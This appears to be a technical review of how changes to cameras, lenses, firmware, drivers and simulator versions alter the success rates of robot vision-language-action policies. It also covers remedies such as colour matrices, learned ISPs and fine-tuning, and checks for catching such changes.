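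Eight settings with two options each give 256 combinations. The team ran 64 of them, with 120 episodes per combination for each of two policies, X-VLA and π0.5. In such a design, half the combinations use each option, so the average effect of a setting is

effect = mean success with the change − mean success without it

Each mean covers 3,840 episodes, so chance would rarely shift it by more than about two points. This design can therefore detect much smaller effects than most robot experiments.

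The number of actions executed before the policy took a new camera image had the largest effect. Reducing it lowered X-VLA's success rate by 24.9 points and raised π0.5's by 5.4. JPEG compression, image size and cropping must therefore each have changed π0.5's average by less than 5.4 points. For X-VLA, the corresponding limit is much looser, at 24.9 points.

Averages can hide bad combinations of settings. X-VLA's success rate ranged from 46.7% to 97.5% across the 64 combinations, a spread about twice the average effect of execution length. Other settings must have contributed, alone or together, but they may not have been the image settings. The test also used only one mild JPEG level, and policies that memorize where objects usually are can still do well on LIBERO.

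### Can a simulator update change a policy's score?

Hwang and colleagues also describe an unintended mismatch between simulator versions. MuJoCo, the simulator behind LIBERO, draws some textures differently in version 3.8.1 than in version 3.1.6, even with identical files. OpenVLA succeeded in 78% of episodes with the newer version and 88% with the older one. OpenVLA's developers had used the older version and reported a success rate of 84.7%.

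Each score comes from 50 episodes, so the comparison is between 39 and 44 successes. A Fisher exact test gives p = 0.29, and a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to +25 points. Matching the episodes by starting position would not make the difference statistically significant. Even if the update had changed only five episodes, all from success to failure, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. A team would need about 220 episodes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap.

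The evidence of an effect is stronger for two changes combined. OpenVLA scored 68% with the newer simulator and a different way of seeding the random object positions, 20 points below the 88% score (p = 0.03). However, this comparison can't separate the effect of the textures from that of the object positions.

### How released code repeats the training steps

Some developers avoid these doubts by copying the training pipeline exactly, including its defects. Hugging Face's *libero_utils.py*, a copy of OpenVLA's evaluation code, takes a clean image from the simulator, rotates it by 180 degrees, compresses it as JPEG and immediately decompresses it. The JPEG step reproduces the compression in the training dataset, which stored its images in that format. The code then shrinks the image with an antialiased Lanczos filter, as in training.

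The same principle applies to a real robot, but the steps may differ. If the camera sent JPEG images and the dataset software compressed them again, the training images were compressed twice, while a live image from the same camera has been compressed only once.

PyTorch's *OpenVLAImagePreprocessor* packages these steps, with JPEG quality 95 and a 224-pixel output by default. Of its four implementations, the default follows the original order and interpolation, but a faster one uses a bicubic filter instead of Lanczos, so switching to it also changes the pixel values.

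The central crop is off by default. According to its model card, OpenVLA was trained for LIBERO on randomly cropped images, so a user who keeps the default may show the policy a slightly wider view than it was trained on.

The function also has to infer the scale of images stored as decimal numbers from their pixel values. If no value exceeds 1, it treats the range as 0 to 1 and multiplies every value by 255. A nearly black frame on a 0–255 scale could meet that condition, and its brightest pixels would then come out white.

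## What happens when a camera, its firmware or its driver changes?

The outcome depends largely on whether the change moves objects within the image. In one benchmark, success rates were almost the same on a second robot rig with new cameras of the same models. In another study, a narrower lens cut a policy's score from 1.00 to 0.50, and a wider one cut it almost to zero. Firmware and driver updates more often alter colour, brightness or timing. Such changes can flip an image classifier's individual predictions, but none of the robot experiments described here included runs of a policy before and after a firmware update.

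### What a new camera changes at the same mount

| What differs | Effect on the image | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour filters | Hues shift by different amounts for different materials | Colour |
| Sensor noise | More or less grain in the same light | Noise |
| Tone curve, sharpening | Mid-tones and edges look different | Brightness |
| Automatic exposure and white balance | The same arm or object causes a different adjustment | Colour and brightness |
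| Field of view | Objects change size and distance from the centre | Geometry |
| Lens distortion | Objects near the edges move and bend | Geometry |
| Shutter type | Moving objects lean, or stop leaning | Geometry during motion |
| Delay | The image shows an earlier moment | Timing |

Colour filters are hard to correct for in software. A pixel's reading in one colour channel is

reading = Σ E(λ) · R(λ) · S(λ)

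where the sum runs over wavelengths λ, E is the light, R the share that the surface reflects and S the sensitivity of the filtered sensor. Suppose the red channel covers just two bands of wavelengths, under equal light. The old camera weights them 0.5 and 0.5, and the new one 0.8 and 0.2. One paint reflects 60% of the first band and 20% of the second, and another paint does the reverse. The old camera reads 0.4 for both, which a gamma of 2.2 stores as 168. The new camera reads 0.52 and 0.28, stored as 189 and 143. If the paints also match in green and blue, no colour matrix can turn the old camera's picture into the new one's.

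Changing a camera's field of view (FOV) changes where objects appear in the image. For an ordinary lens, an object's distance from the image centre is proportional to 1/tan(FOV/2). Replacing a 60° lens with a 70° one multiplies that distance by tan 30°/tan 35°, or 0.82, so an object that was 100 pixels from the centre is now 82 pixels from it. If 640 pixels spanned 400 mm with the old lens, a policy trained with that lens might reach 11 mm too close to the centre.

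Cropping and enlarging the new image could undo that change, but it would not remove a difference in distortion. A simple model of distortion is

r(new) = r · (1 + k · r²)

where r is the distance from the centre, in units of focal length. With k at −0.1, a point at r = 0.5 moves inward by 2.5%, about 7 pixels with the 60° lens. A point at r = 0.1 hardly moves.

The type of shutter matters only when something moves. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, while a rolling shutter exposes them one after another. If it takes 20 milliseconds to go from the top row to the bottom, a gripper moving sideways at 0.3 metres per second travels 6 mm in that time. In the same 640-pixel image, its upright edges lean by about 10 pixels.

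### Two units of the same model

Two cameras of the same model are not identical. Hansen and colleagues note that manufacturing variation alone can change the statistics of RAW images.

The best robot evidence comes from *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for other laboratories to copy. It uses an SO-101 arm in a photographic light box with lamps at about 5600 kelvin. A RealSense D455 faces down from the top, and a $14 webcam is mounted on the wrist. Builders first adjust the top camera until its measured position and angles are within 1 cm and 1° of the target. A 1° tilt would still shift the view by about 22 mm at the target depth of 1.25 m, so they also overlay the live picture on a reference image and correct any remaining offset by eye.

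A person with no experience of the benchmark built a second rig at another location, with different units of the same camera, light box and arm models. The team ran four trained policies on it. The table gives their success rates in percent. The altered tasks use new colours, objects or numbers of repetitions.

| Policy | Familiar tasks, original | Familiar tasks, copy | Altered tasks, original | Altered tasks, copy |
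|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 21 | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| SmolVLA | 29 | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| π0 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| π0.5 | 53 | 54 | 39 | 38 |

On the familiar tasks, the four policies together succeeded in 34% of 600 attempts on the original rig and 34% of 200 on the copy. A simple 95% interval for the difference is about 8 points either way. For π0.5 alone it is about 16 points, so the close match in the table is partly luck.

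The whole rig changed, so this is a broader test than swapping a camera. If the new cameras had greatly reduced performance, the drop would have shown up unless some other difference offset it. But there was only one copy, and its builder had carefully matched the lighting and views, so the result does not show that a team can replace a camera and skip the alignment. The build instructions also specify no exposure or white-balance settings, so the experiment provides little evidence about which camera mode makes a rig easier to copy.

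Further tests on the original rig show why alignment matters. Huang and colleagues moved the wrist camera 2 cm to the left, and π0.5's successes on three tasks fell from 26 to 7 out of 45. Switching off the box's lamps instead, leaving only room light, reduced them from 26 to 14. ACT was more sensitive to the light. It could do only one of the three tasks, folding a towel. Its successes fell from 9 to 6 out of 15 with the camera moved, and to 1 with the lamps off.

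The loss in dim light contrasts with Cowling's experiment, where π0.5 did equally well in a bright and a dim room. The tasks differed, room light may have entered the box unevenly, and the cameras may have adjusted their exposure differently.

A small mounting error can look like a fault in the new camera's colours or firmware. When Hwang and colleagues rotated the third-person camera by 2° in LIBERO, X-VLA's successes fell from 116 to 101 out of 120. A 10° rotation left only 10 successes. When they rotated the wrist camera by 10°, X-VLA still succeeded 113 times, but π0.5 fell from 108 successes to 63. A fair test of a replacement camera therefore requires checking its position and angle first.

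### A different lens

In *Rethinking Camera Choice*, Xue, Min and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 with a 180° wrist-mounted fisheye camera, then replaced the lens with 150° and 220° lenses and ran the trained policy with each. They also trained a second version on randomly enlarged or shrunk images, to teach it not to depend on the size of objects in the image.

In a separate test, the team kept the original lens and enlarged or shrank its images, so the effect of a new lens can be compared with the effect of object size alone. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for completing part of the task.

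| Change | Size of objects | Standard training | Random-size training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 150° lens | about 1.2× | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Enlarged images | 1.18× | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| 220° lens | about 0.8× | 0.0025 | 0.60 |
| Shrunken images | 0.87× | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| Shrunken images | 0.77× | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.0025 may be a misprint. The paper's real-robot tests normally use 20 trials and award points in halves or quarters, which could produce an average of 0.025 but not 0.0025.

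Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to changes in how large objects appeared, and the robot's mistakes support this explanation. When objects looked larger, the policy acted as if they were closer and closed the gripper too early. When they looked smaller, it reached too far and often hit them. Random-size training also recovered most of the performance lost with the narrower lens.

Size does not seem to be the only factor. After random-size training, the policy scored at least 0.975 on shrunken images but only 0.60 with the 220° lens. Stronger distortion is a likely cause, and differences in sharpness, brightness or colour could also contribute. The comparison is imperfect because shrinking an image leaves a black border, whereas a wider lens fills that space with more of the room.

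A new camera model may also have its lens in a different part of the housing, which shifts the viewpoint even at the same mount. In the main tests of *VersaCamVLA*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) moved the cameras but did not swap camera models. On a real two-armed robot, π0.5's success rate fell from 42% at the training viewpoints to 13% at new ones. Their own system's success rate fell by less than a percentage point in a similar simulated test. That system receives each camera's position, angle and focal length along with the image. These values describe the camera's geometry, so a policy could not use them to detect that a new sensor records red differently.

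### A different sensor

Older experiments on image recognition separate the effects of colour and noise from those of geometry more cleanly. In 2019, Hansen and colleagues simulated how two sensors would have recorded each picture in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Every object stayed in the same place, while colour response, noise and black level changed. They trained MobileNet, a small image classifier, on one sensor's images and tested it on the other's.

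When the sensor changed, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points with an image signal processor (ISP) tuned to each sensor, and by about 22 points, from 53.9% to 31.7%, with RAW images. The tuned ISP brought both sensors' images closer to a standard picture, which hid most of the difference between them. A policy that takes RAW images would lose this protection.

Most robot cameras deliver processed images, so the smaller loss is more relevant. It may understate the effect of a real camera change, because both simulated cameras used the same ISP design. Cameras from two manufacturers would also differ in tone curve, sharpening and automatic adjustments. The team checked its method on 4,000 real photographs, but these came from only one of the two sensors.

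Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) compared real phone cameras in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They fixed five phones in front of a monitor in a dark room and photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks with each phone. One classifier, MobileNetV2, then labelled all the photos.

The team called an image unstable if the classifier labelled it correctly from at least one phone and clearly wrongly from at least one other. Instability is the share of images that are unstable. An image labelled wrongly from every phone does not count as unstable, even if the wrong labels differ.

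Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%, but 14% to 17% of the images were unstable, meaning they were labelled correctly on one phone and incorrectly on another. Average accuracy can hide this disagreement. For example, suppose two phones each label 60 of 100 images correctly, but only 52 of those images are the same. Each phone is then right on 8 images that the other gets wrong, so 16% of the images are unstable even though the phones are equally accurate.

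Differences between phones did not cause all of this instability. Repeated photos from a single phone were sometimes unstable too, though less often than photos from different phones. In one example, two photos taken about a second apart with the same untouched phone produced the labels "bubble" and "water bottle". Comparing five phones also gives more chances for a disagreement than comparing two.

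For most unstable images, the classifier's confidence was low for both its right and its wrong answers, so a small change was enough to flip the label. A robot policy outputs movements instead of labels, and a slightly different movement is often harmless. The closest parallel is probably a choice, such as which of two similar objects to pick up or when to close the gripper.

### A firmware update

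A firmware update can change the image even if nobody touches the camera. Unless the update alters the crop or lens correction, objects stay in the same place in the frame, and only colour, brightness, noise and timing can change. For example, an Intel update fixed incorrect exposure at 60 frames per second. The new colour matrix in libcamera has a similar effect, although it runs on the computer. Both changes are documented, but without measurements of how a policy performed before and after.

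The closest measurement again comes from image recognition. Cidon and colleagues converted the same RAW photos with two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins for two image signal processors (ISPs). The classifier was right about 54.75% of the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% of the Photoshop versions. For 14.11% of the photos, it was right about one version and wrong about the other.

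These figures show how an update can help on average and still break things that used to work. Let a be the share of images that the classifier got right only in the ImageMagick version, and b the share it got right only in the Photoshop version. If the instability figure compares the two versions of each photo, then

a + b = 14.1

a − b = 4.8

so a is about 9.4% and b about 4.7%. Switching from Photoshop to ImageMagick would raise accuracy by nearly five points, yet about one image in twenty would go from right to wrong. A robot's average success rate could likewise rise after an update while one of its tasks got worse.

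The 14% is a share of all images, not of the disagreement between phones. It is unclear how much of that disagreement ISPs caused. Cidon and colleagues conclude that image processing and compression explain most of it. But in another of their tests, converting RAW photos from an iPhone and a Samsung phone with the same program lowered instability by only 11.5%, in relative terms, compared with the phones' own JPEGs.

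If ISPs and compression were the main cause, converting the phones' RAW files the same way should have helped more. The team suggests that the phones may already have partly processed their "RAW" files. Differences between the sensors and lenses, or ordinary noise, could also explain much of the instability. Two unrelated desktop programs may also differ more than two versions of one camera's firmware.

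The simulations by Liu and colleagues suggest that a new exposure target would usually affect robots more than a moderate change in contrast or white balance would, except those running models as sensitive to colour as WM4A-Cosmos.

### A driver or software update

A driver update can change the image format, the default settings or how the computer decodes each frame. It can also restore automatic modes that a team had switched off.

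Differences in JPEG decoding had a small effect in the phone study. Cidon and colleagues ran the classifier on five phones using identical stored photos, so the cameras played no part, and only 0.64% of the images were unstable. Two of the phones decoded the JPEG files into different pixels from the other three. The instability disappeared with PNG files, which lose no detail, so differences between the phones' processors had no measurable effect.

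Changing the compression mattered more than changing the decoder. When the team saved the same photos at JPEG qualities of 100, 85 and 50, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the images were unstable. Across four file formats at their default settings, 9.7% were unstable. An update that makes a camera send JPEG instead of uncompressed frames is therefore more of a concern than one that replaces the decoder. In the robot simulations, however, mild JPEG compression caused at most a small loss in task success.

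An update can also make images arrive later. If a new driver holds two extra frames in a queue at 30 frames per second, each image is 67 milliseconds older when the policy receives it. An arm moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 20 mm in that time. If the joint readings arrive without the extra delay, they also won't match the arm's position in the image. Each image would look normal, so comparing still images would not reveal the problem.

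A software update can lower a policy's success rate without changing the camera or image pipeline, for example by changing the number of actions the robot executes between camera images. This number had the largest effect in the tests by Hwang and colleagues. π0.5 succeeded in 391 of 400 LIBERO episodes with the 10 actions given in its documentation, but in 365 with the 50 stored in its configuration file.

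## Can a policy be made to work with a different image pipeline?

A policy can probably be made to work with a different image pipeline if the change affects only brightness, colour or noise, but none of the experiments described here repaired a policy after a camera swap or firmware update. The closest results come from experiments that changed the lighting. In dim light, a frozen policy (one whose weights stay unchanged) on one real robot succeeded in 67% of attempts with a learned ISP and in none with its usual fixed pipeline. Simpler remedies exist, but each corrects only part of the difference between two pipelines.

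| Approach | What it needs | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the new camera's colours to the old one's | Chart photos from both cameras, locked settings | Overall brightness, most colour differences | Clipped highlights, noise, sharpening, geometry |
| Train an ISP for the frozen policy | RAW images, demonstrations, the policy's weights | Brightness, colour, tone, some noise | Clipped highlights, motion blur, geometry |
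| Choose camera settings for the model | Control of the camera, several captures per scene | Clipping and noise, before they occur | The camera's own colour processing, geometry |
| Restore the image | Matching pairs of good and altered images | Damage like that in the pairs | Other kinds of change |
| Retrain the policy | Varied training images, a new network design or new demonstrations | Potentially any change, geometry included | Changes that the training did not prepare it for |

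### Matching colours with a chart

A team can photograph the same colour chart with both cameras and calculate a matrix that converts the new camera's colours to the old one's. *LEGS* used this method to make simulated images, built from a phone's video, resemble those from the robot's RealSense camera. It took the median colour of each of the chart's 24 patches and converted the stored values to linear light.

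For a replacement camera, let Q be a table of 24 rows and three columns with the new camera's linear red, green and blue values for each patch. Let P hold the old camera's values. The aim is a 3×3 matrix M that brings QM as close as possible to P. Least squares chooses the M with the smallest total squared error,

E(M) = ‖P − QM‖²

At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

−2Qᵀ(P − QM) = 0

Rearranging gives QᵀQM = QᵀP, and therefore

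M = (QᵀQ)⁻¹QᵀP

The chart supplies 72 values for nine unknowns, which limits the influence of an error in any one patch. The patches need varied colours, because with greys alone the three columns of Q would be proportional and QᵀQ would have no inverse. In use, the robot's program converts each frame to linear values, multiplies every pixel by M, clips the results to the range from 0 to 1 and applies the tone curve again.

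The matrix has to be applied to linear values because mixing light and then applying a tone curve gives a different result from mixing the stored values. Suppose the old camera's red equals 0.7 times the new camera's red plus 0.3 times its green. A red patch with a linear red of 0.8 and green of 0.02 should then get a linear red of 0.566, which becomes a stored value of 197 at a gamma of 2.2. Applying the same weights to the stored values, 230 and 43, gives 174. Weights of 0.82 and 0.18 would fix this patch, but a green patch with a linear red of 0.02 and green of 0.8 would then get a stored red of 77 instead of 137.

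*LEGS* converts stored values with the standard sRGB curve. If a camera uses a different curve, the converted values aren't truly linear. The chart's grey patches can show whether this has happened, since their linear values should be proportional to the share of light each patch reflects.

The camera settings also have to stay constant. If a red object made automatic white balance lower the red gain, a matrix fitted before that change would pass the error on to the policy. For this reason, *LEGS* turned off automatic exposure and white balance on both devices. However, when the team compared automatic and fixed settings, it found no clear loss in automatic mode.

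No matrix can recover clipped highlights. If one spot is just bright enough to reach the sensor's maximum and another is three times brighter, both read 1, so the matrix produces the same output for both. The matrix can also push other bright colours above 1, and the program then clips them.

A more flexible colour correction isn't always better. *LEGS* matched its simulated objects to photographs by scaling each colour channel by its own factor, between 0.5 and 3. The team also tried a fuller correction that matched the spread of colours, but it needed factors above 6, which clipped some colours and shifted hues.

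Across three tasks and three models, policies trained on the calibrated images succeeded in 60 of 90 attempts, against 30 of 90 for policies trained on cruder, uncalibrated images. But the two sets of images also had differently rendered backgrounds, and the robot's camera ran in different modes, so the experiments do not show how much the matrix itself helped. The method also requires a chart photo from the old camera, so a team should take one before that camera breaks.

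### Training an ISP for a frozen policy

A colour matrix stays the same whatever the camera records. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network, RawVLA, that updates the ISP settings while the robot is running. The network has about 890,000 parameters and works in five steps.

1. It combines the latest six RAW frames to reduce noise. Where an earlier frame differs strongly from the current one, it counts for less, so a moving arm does not smear.
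2. It summarises brightness and colour separately. The brightness summary includes histograms and the shares of nearly black and nearly clipped pixels. The colour summary uses only ratios, such as red to green, which stay the same when the light doubles.
3. Two small recurrent networks, one for brightness and one for colour, combine these summaries with the previous settings and a memory of earlier frames. This helps to prevent sudden jumps in the image.
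4. From the two memories, or states, it predicts an exposure correction e, white-balance gains W, a colour matrix A and a tone curve T.
5. It applies them to the denoised frame X to produce the policy's image Y:

Y = T(2ᵉ · A · W · X)

RawVLA limits values to the range from 0 to 1 before and after the tone curve. The three white-balance gains always multiply to one, so white balance cannot act as a second exposure control. All three colour channels share one tone curve, which keeps the curve from becoming a second white-balance control.

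To train RawVLA, the team replayed successful demonstrations in simulation under different lights. Each altered image therefore came with an action that had worked. The frozen policy predicts an action a from Y, and the loss L measures how far it is from the demonstrated action. The chain rule carries the error back to the ISP settings θ:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂Y · ∂Y/∂θ

The middle term describes how the policy's action responds to the image, so the method requires access to the policy's weights. Each policy also needs its own ISP. Two small extra terms in the loss keep the average brightness near 0.48 and the colours within the simulator's usual range. With the action loss alone, the policies never succeeded in dim light in either benchmark.

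Across three VLAs and five light levels on LIBERO, RawVLA averaged 68.8% success, compared with 43.0% for a fixed ISP. Four earlier learned ISPs averaged between 9.5% and 42.3%, all below the fixed ISP. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent.

| Light | LIBERO, fixed ISP | LIBERO, RawVLA | RoboTwin, fixed ISP | RoboTwin, RawVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely dim | 4 | 39 | 17 | 26 |
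| Dim | 60 | 89 | 51 | 64 |
| Normal | 97 | 96 | 71 | 68 |
| Bright | 76 | 82 | 56 | 65 |
| Extremely bright | 22 | 67 | 38 | 63 |
| Average | 52 | 74 | 47 | 57 |

The two ISPs were nearly equal in normal light. The RoboTwin percentages correspond to about 127 rollouts per light level, although the paper describes 650. If the number was about 127, the three-point loss in normal light is four rollouts.

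The LIBERO average may overstate RawVLA's benefit because RawVLA was trained on the same five light levels used in the test, while the fixed ISP could not adapt to them. The paper also gives conflicting scores for RawVLA with Qwen3-OFT, such as 82.5% and 43.4% in bright scenes. Using the lower scores would reduce the overall average to 65.2%, still well above the fixed ISP's. RawVLA barely helped the two world-action models, adding 1.5 points to one and 0.1 to the other.

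Liu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real two-armed robot with three industrial cameras. They fine-tuned the policy on 909 demonstrations in normal light and then froze it. They trained RawVLA on the recorded RAW images and on copies darkened by six stops and made noisier.

In 50 attempts at each of four tasks, RawVLA succeeded 75% of the time in normal light, compared with 76.5% for the fixed ISP. In dim light, RawVLA succeeded 66.5% of the time. The fixed ISP produced almost black images in dim light, and the robot never started moving. RawVLA's dim-light results ranged from 92% for putting objects in a bowl to 30% for stacking blocks and covering them with a cup.

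All these tests changed the lighting but kept the same cameras. If a new sensor recorded different RAW colours, the policy would probably need further training on suitable RAW images, each paired with the correct action.

### Would automatic exposure do as well?

The fixed ISP is a weak baseline because many cameras automatically raise their exposure in dim light. Liu and colleagues didn't test automatic exposure, but some of their other results suggest how much it might help.

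When the team rescaled the RAW-like images on LIBERO to their original brightness, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of rollouts after eight stops of darkening and 92% after three stops of brightening. These images had no added noise, and in the noise test π0.5's success collapsed between four and five stops. Correcting brightness therefore recovers most of the lost success until noise becomes severe.

Exposure was also RawVLA's most important control. Switching it off lowered π0.5's RoboTwin average from 57% to 43%, more than switching off any other control. However, a version trained only to keep the average brightness near its target scored 44%, slightly below the fixed ISP's 47%. Nothing in its training stopped it from tinting the image, so it is an imperfect stand-in for automatic exposure.

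These tests leave out that a real camera can also lengthen its exposure to collect more light. Suppose the light falls by six stops, or a factor of 64, and the camera raises its exposure time from 5 to 33 milliseconds. The sensor then collects about a tenth of the original light, and gain has to supply only the remaining 3.3 stops. π0.5 handled that much gain well in the noise test. On the real robot, automatic exposure might therefore have closed much of the gap between 0% and 66.5%, though with more motion blur.

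In bright scenes, automatic exposure could do better than RawVLA because it can adjust the exposure before capture to prevent clipping, while RawVLA receives the image after any clipping has occurred. A fair test would compare RawVLA with automatic exposure and then try the two together.

### Choosing camera settings for the model

Automatic exposure normally aims for a picture that looks good to people. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, instead chose the picture that suited an image classifier. Their method, Lens, photographs a scene with several camera settings and keeps the image with the highest confidence:

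best setting = argmax over p of [max over c of P(c | image taken with p)]

where p is a camera setting and c a possible label. Lens needs no correct labels and does not change the classifier.

The tests used two sets of photographs. For ImageNet-ES, a 2024 dataset, researchers displayed pictures on a screen and photographed them using 27 combinations of gain, exposure time and aperture. They also took five shots of each picture with automatic settings. Baek and colleagues added ImageNet-ES Diverse, which replaces the screen with objects that emit no light, photographed under six lighting conditions. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifiers in percent.

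| Dataset | Automatic exposure | Best fixed setting | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES | 59.8 | 73.4 | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 34.2 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 77.3 |

Lens did much better than automatic exposure on both datasets. On the second, it beat the best fixed setting by only 1.5 points, though finding that setting required the correct labels. The automatic shots may also be an unusually weak baseline. On ImageNet-ES, even randomly chosen settings averaged 65.6%, and the glowing screen may have skewed the camera's metering in the automatic shots.

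A classifier can be confident and wrong, so Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, combined several captures instead of relying on one. Their method looks for captures whose internal features resemble those of ordinary photographs:

distance = (1/L) · Σ (‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖σ² − σ₀²‖²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the features at each of the model's L layers, and μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference values. The method keeps the closest captures, makes several altered copies of each, discards the least certain predictions and takes a majority vote.

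With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, this raised accuracy from 49% with automatic exposure to 88% on ImageNet-ES, and from 38% to 67% on the Diverse set. Lens reached 82% and 61% on the two sets with the same model. Random digital changes to the hue, saturation and brightness of the automatic shots usually lowered accuracy, by as much as eight points.

Both papers tested recognition of still pictures, and robot control is harder. All 27 captures take 2.41 seconds. The 18 fastest take 0.16 seconds, but an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 48 mm in that time, so the captures would show different moments of the motion. Many policies also output continuous movements, which have no label confidence to compare. Im and colleagues recommend their method for static scenes, such as surveillance and inspection.

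A robotics team could avoid the timing problem by choosing the settings once before each session, while the arm is still. It could compare the captures with the policy's own training images instead of with general photographs. Neither paper tested this.

### Preparing the policy for altered images

If a team can retrain the policy, the easiest option is colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images and needs no new demonstrations. Fu and colleagues object that no training set can cover every disturbance, and that a model may memorise particular noise patterns instead of learning to ignore noise in general. Random changes can still work well when they match the actual change in the camera's images, as random resizing did for the narrower lens in the experiment by Xue and colleagues.

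Fu and colleagues changed the network instead of the data. Their model, StableVLA, has a new projector between the image encoder and the language model. The encoder describes each patch of the image with many numbers, called channels. The new projector measures how each pair of channels varies together across the image and turns the result into a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = sigmoid(τ · QᵀK)

K holds the image features, Q is a learned transformation of them, and τ is a learned scale. The gate is meant to shut out noise, on the assumption that useful channels vary together while noise varies independently. However, the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so an unrelated channel would still pass at half strength unless the learned transformation made its value negative.

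Filtering can also remove fine detail needed for grasping, so StableVLA keeps an ordinary projector and adds the filtered features to its output.

On LIBERO, StableVLA succeeded in 97% of rollouts with clean images and 67% at the harshest corruption level. VLA-Adapter, the model it builds on, succeeded in 96% and 40%. Neither model was trained on corrupted images. StableVLA's new projector slightly reduced success on LIBERO's long tasks with clean images, from 94.4% to 93.6%.

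The gain was much smaller on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row. At the harshest level, the average number of completed tasks rose from 1.44 to 1.51. In a real packing task with corrupted images, StableVLA succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 20% for VLA-Adapter. The LIBERO averages include effects such as fog and snow, so they do not show how much StableVLA would help with a new camera.

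### Restoring the image

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, left the policy unchanged and trained a separate network to repair its images. Their Corruption Restoration Transformer learned from 48,660 pairs of clean and damaged simulator frames, using the loss

L = 10 · pixel error + structural error + 0.05 · adversarial error

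The structural term compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. The adversarial term comes from a second network trained to distinguish restored frames from clean ones, which discourages blurry repairs.

The table gives success rates in percent without and with restoration.

| Policy and benchmark | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Black lines over half the image | Black square in the centre |
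|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 90 → 89 | 87 → 79 | 2 → 87 | 65 → 89 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 43 → 33 | 13 → 4 | 0 → 3 | 16 → 11 |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World | 58 → 47 | 28 → 35 | 21 → 32 | 33 → 41 |

Restoration helped π0.5 most when parts of the image were missing, but made it worse under noise that the policy already tolerated. SmolVLA lost 10 or 11 points when restoration was applied to clean images. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest running the restoration network only after detecting damage, which would avoid this loss. The network takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image.

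The network trained on successful runs of the same benchmark tasks, so it may have filled in the black square partly from memorized training images. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it could add an object that isn't there. The tests did not include exposure or white-balance changes. To correct for a pipeline change, the network would need pairs of images of the same scene processed by the old and new pipelines.

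### Fine-tuning on images from the new camera

Fine-tuning continues the policy's training with demonstrations from the new camera. In principle, the policy can then adapt to a new field of view and lens distortion as well as new colours. However, the experiments described here do not show how many demonstrations this would take.

*LEGS* describes a partly similar case. Its simulator stores the robot's motions separately from the images, so it can redraw old demonstrations with new objects and tables. Redrawing 50 demonstrations takes about 0.1 hours of computing, while recording them again would take an operator more than 1.5 hours.

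The team trained policies on 50 demonstrations divided among four combinations of objects and table. With the new objects and the new table, these policies succeeded in 50%, 40% and 30% of attempts on the three tasks. Policies trained on 200 demonstrations with only the original objects and table succeeded in 10% of attempts on each task. When only the table changed, the policies trained on the 200 original demonstrations did as well or better. Each result comes from ten attempts. A change in colour processing is more like a new table than a new object, so a policy trained on enough varied demonstrations may not need fine-tuning for it.

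The same idea could reduce the work after a firmware update. If a team saved RAW images with its demonstrations, it could reprocess them with the new tone curve, colour matrix and compression, and fine-tune the policy without recording new demonstrations. If the manufacturer does not publish these settings, the team might have to estimate them from photos of a test chart. If the team saved only JPEG or video frames, it could convert them only roughly to the new settings.

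If some robots keep the old camera, fine-tuning on new images alone could make the policy worse on those robots. Mixing old and new demonstrations should reduce that risk.

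## How can a pipeline change be caught before it causes failures?

It makes sense to check the settings and the images first, because these checks can reveal many pipeline changes within minutes. Only rollouts show whether a change lowers the success rate, but they are slow. A team needs about 40 rollouts per condition to detect a fall from 70% to 40%, and about 200 to detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

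| Check | Time | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and versions | Seconds | Changed modes, new software | Processing that the camera does not expose |
| Image statistics | Seconds, once scripted | Drift in brightness or colour | Moved objects, the cause of the drift |
| Chart photographs | Minutes | Which processing step changed | Reactions to a moving arm, delay |
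| Replay of stored frames | Minutes | New decoding, resizing or normalisation | Any change inside the camera |
| Encoder distance | Minutes | Which changes to test first | Delay, whether the policy will fail |
| Rollouts | An hour to a day | Lower success | Small losses, the cause of a loss |

### Recorded settings and software versions

Version numbers helped explain a similar problem in breast-cancer screening. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested a commercial AI tool on three years of X-ray images from a Scottish programme. The tool stayed the same, but the share of women it would have recalled for further tests jumped on a different date for each machine. Version numbers stored in the image files showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software. The tool's monthly recall rates rose from 8% to 13% before the upgrade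 to 24% to 39% after it. The first human reader's rate stayed below 8% throughout, so looking at the images might not have revealed the problem.

A robotics team can save the camera's serial number, firmware version, driver and library versions, image format and every control value with each recording. A script can then compare the current values with those from the demonstrations to find any changes.

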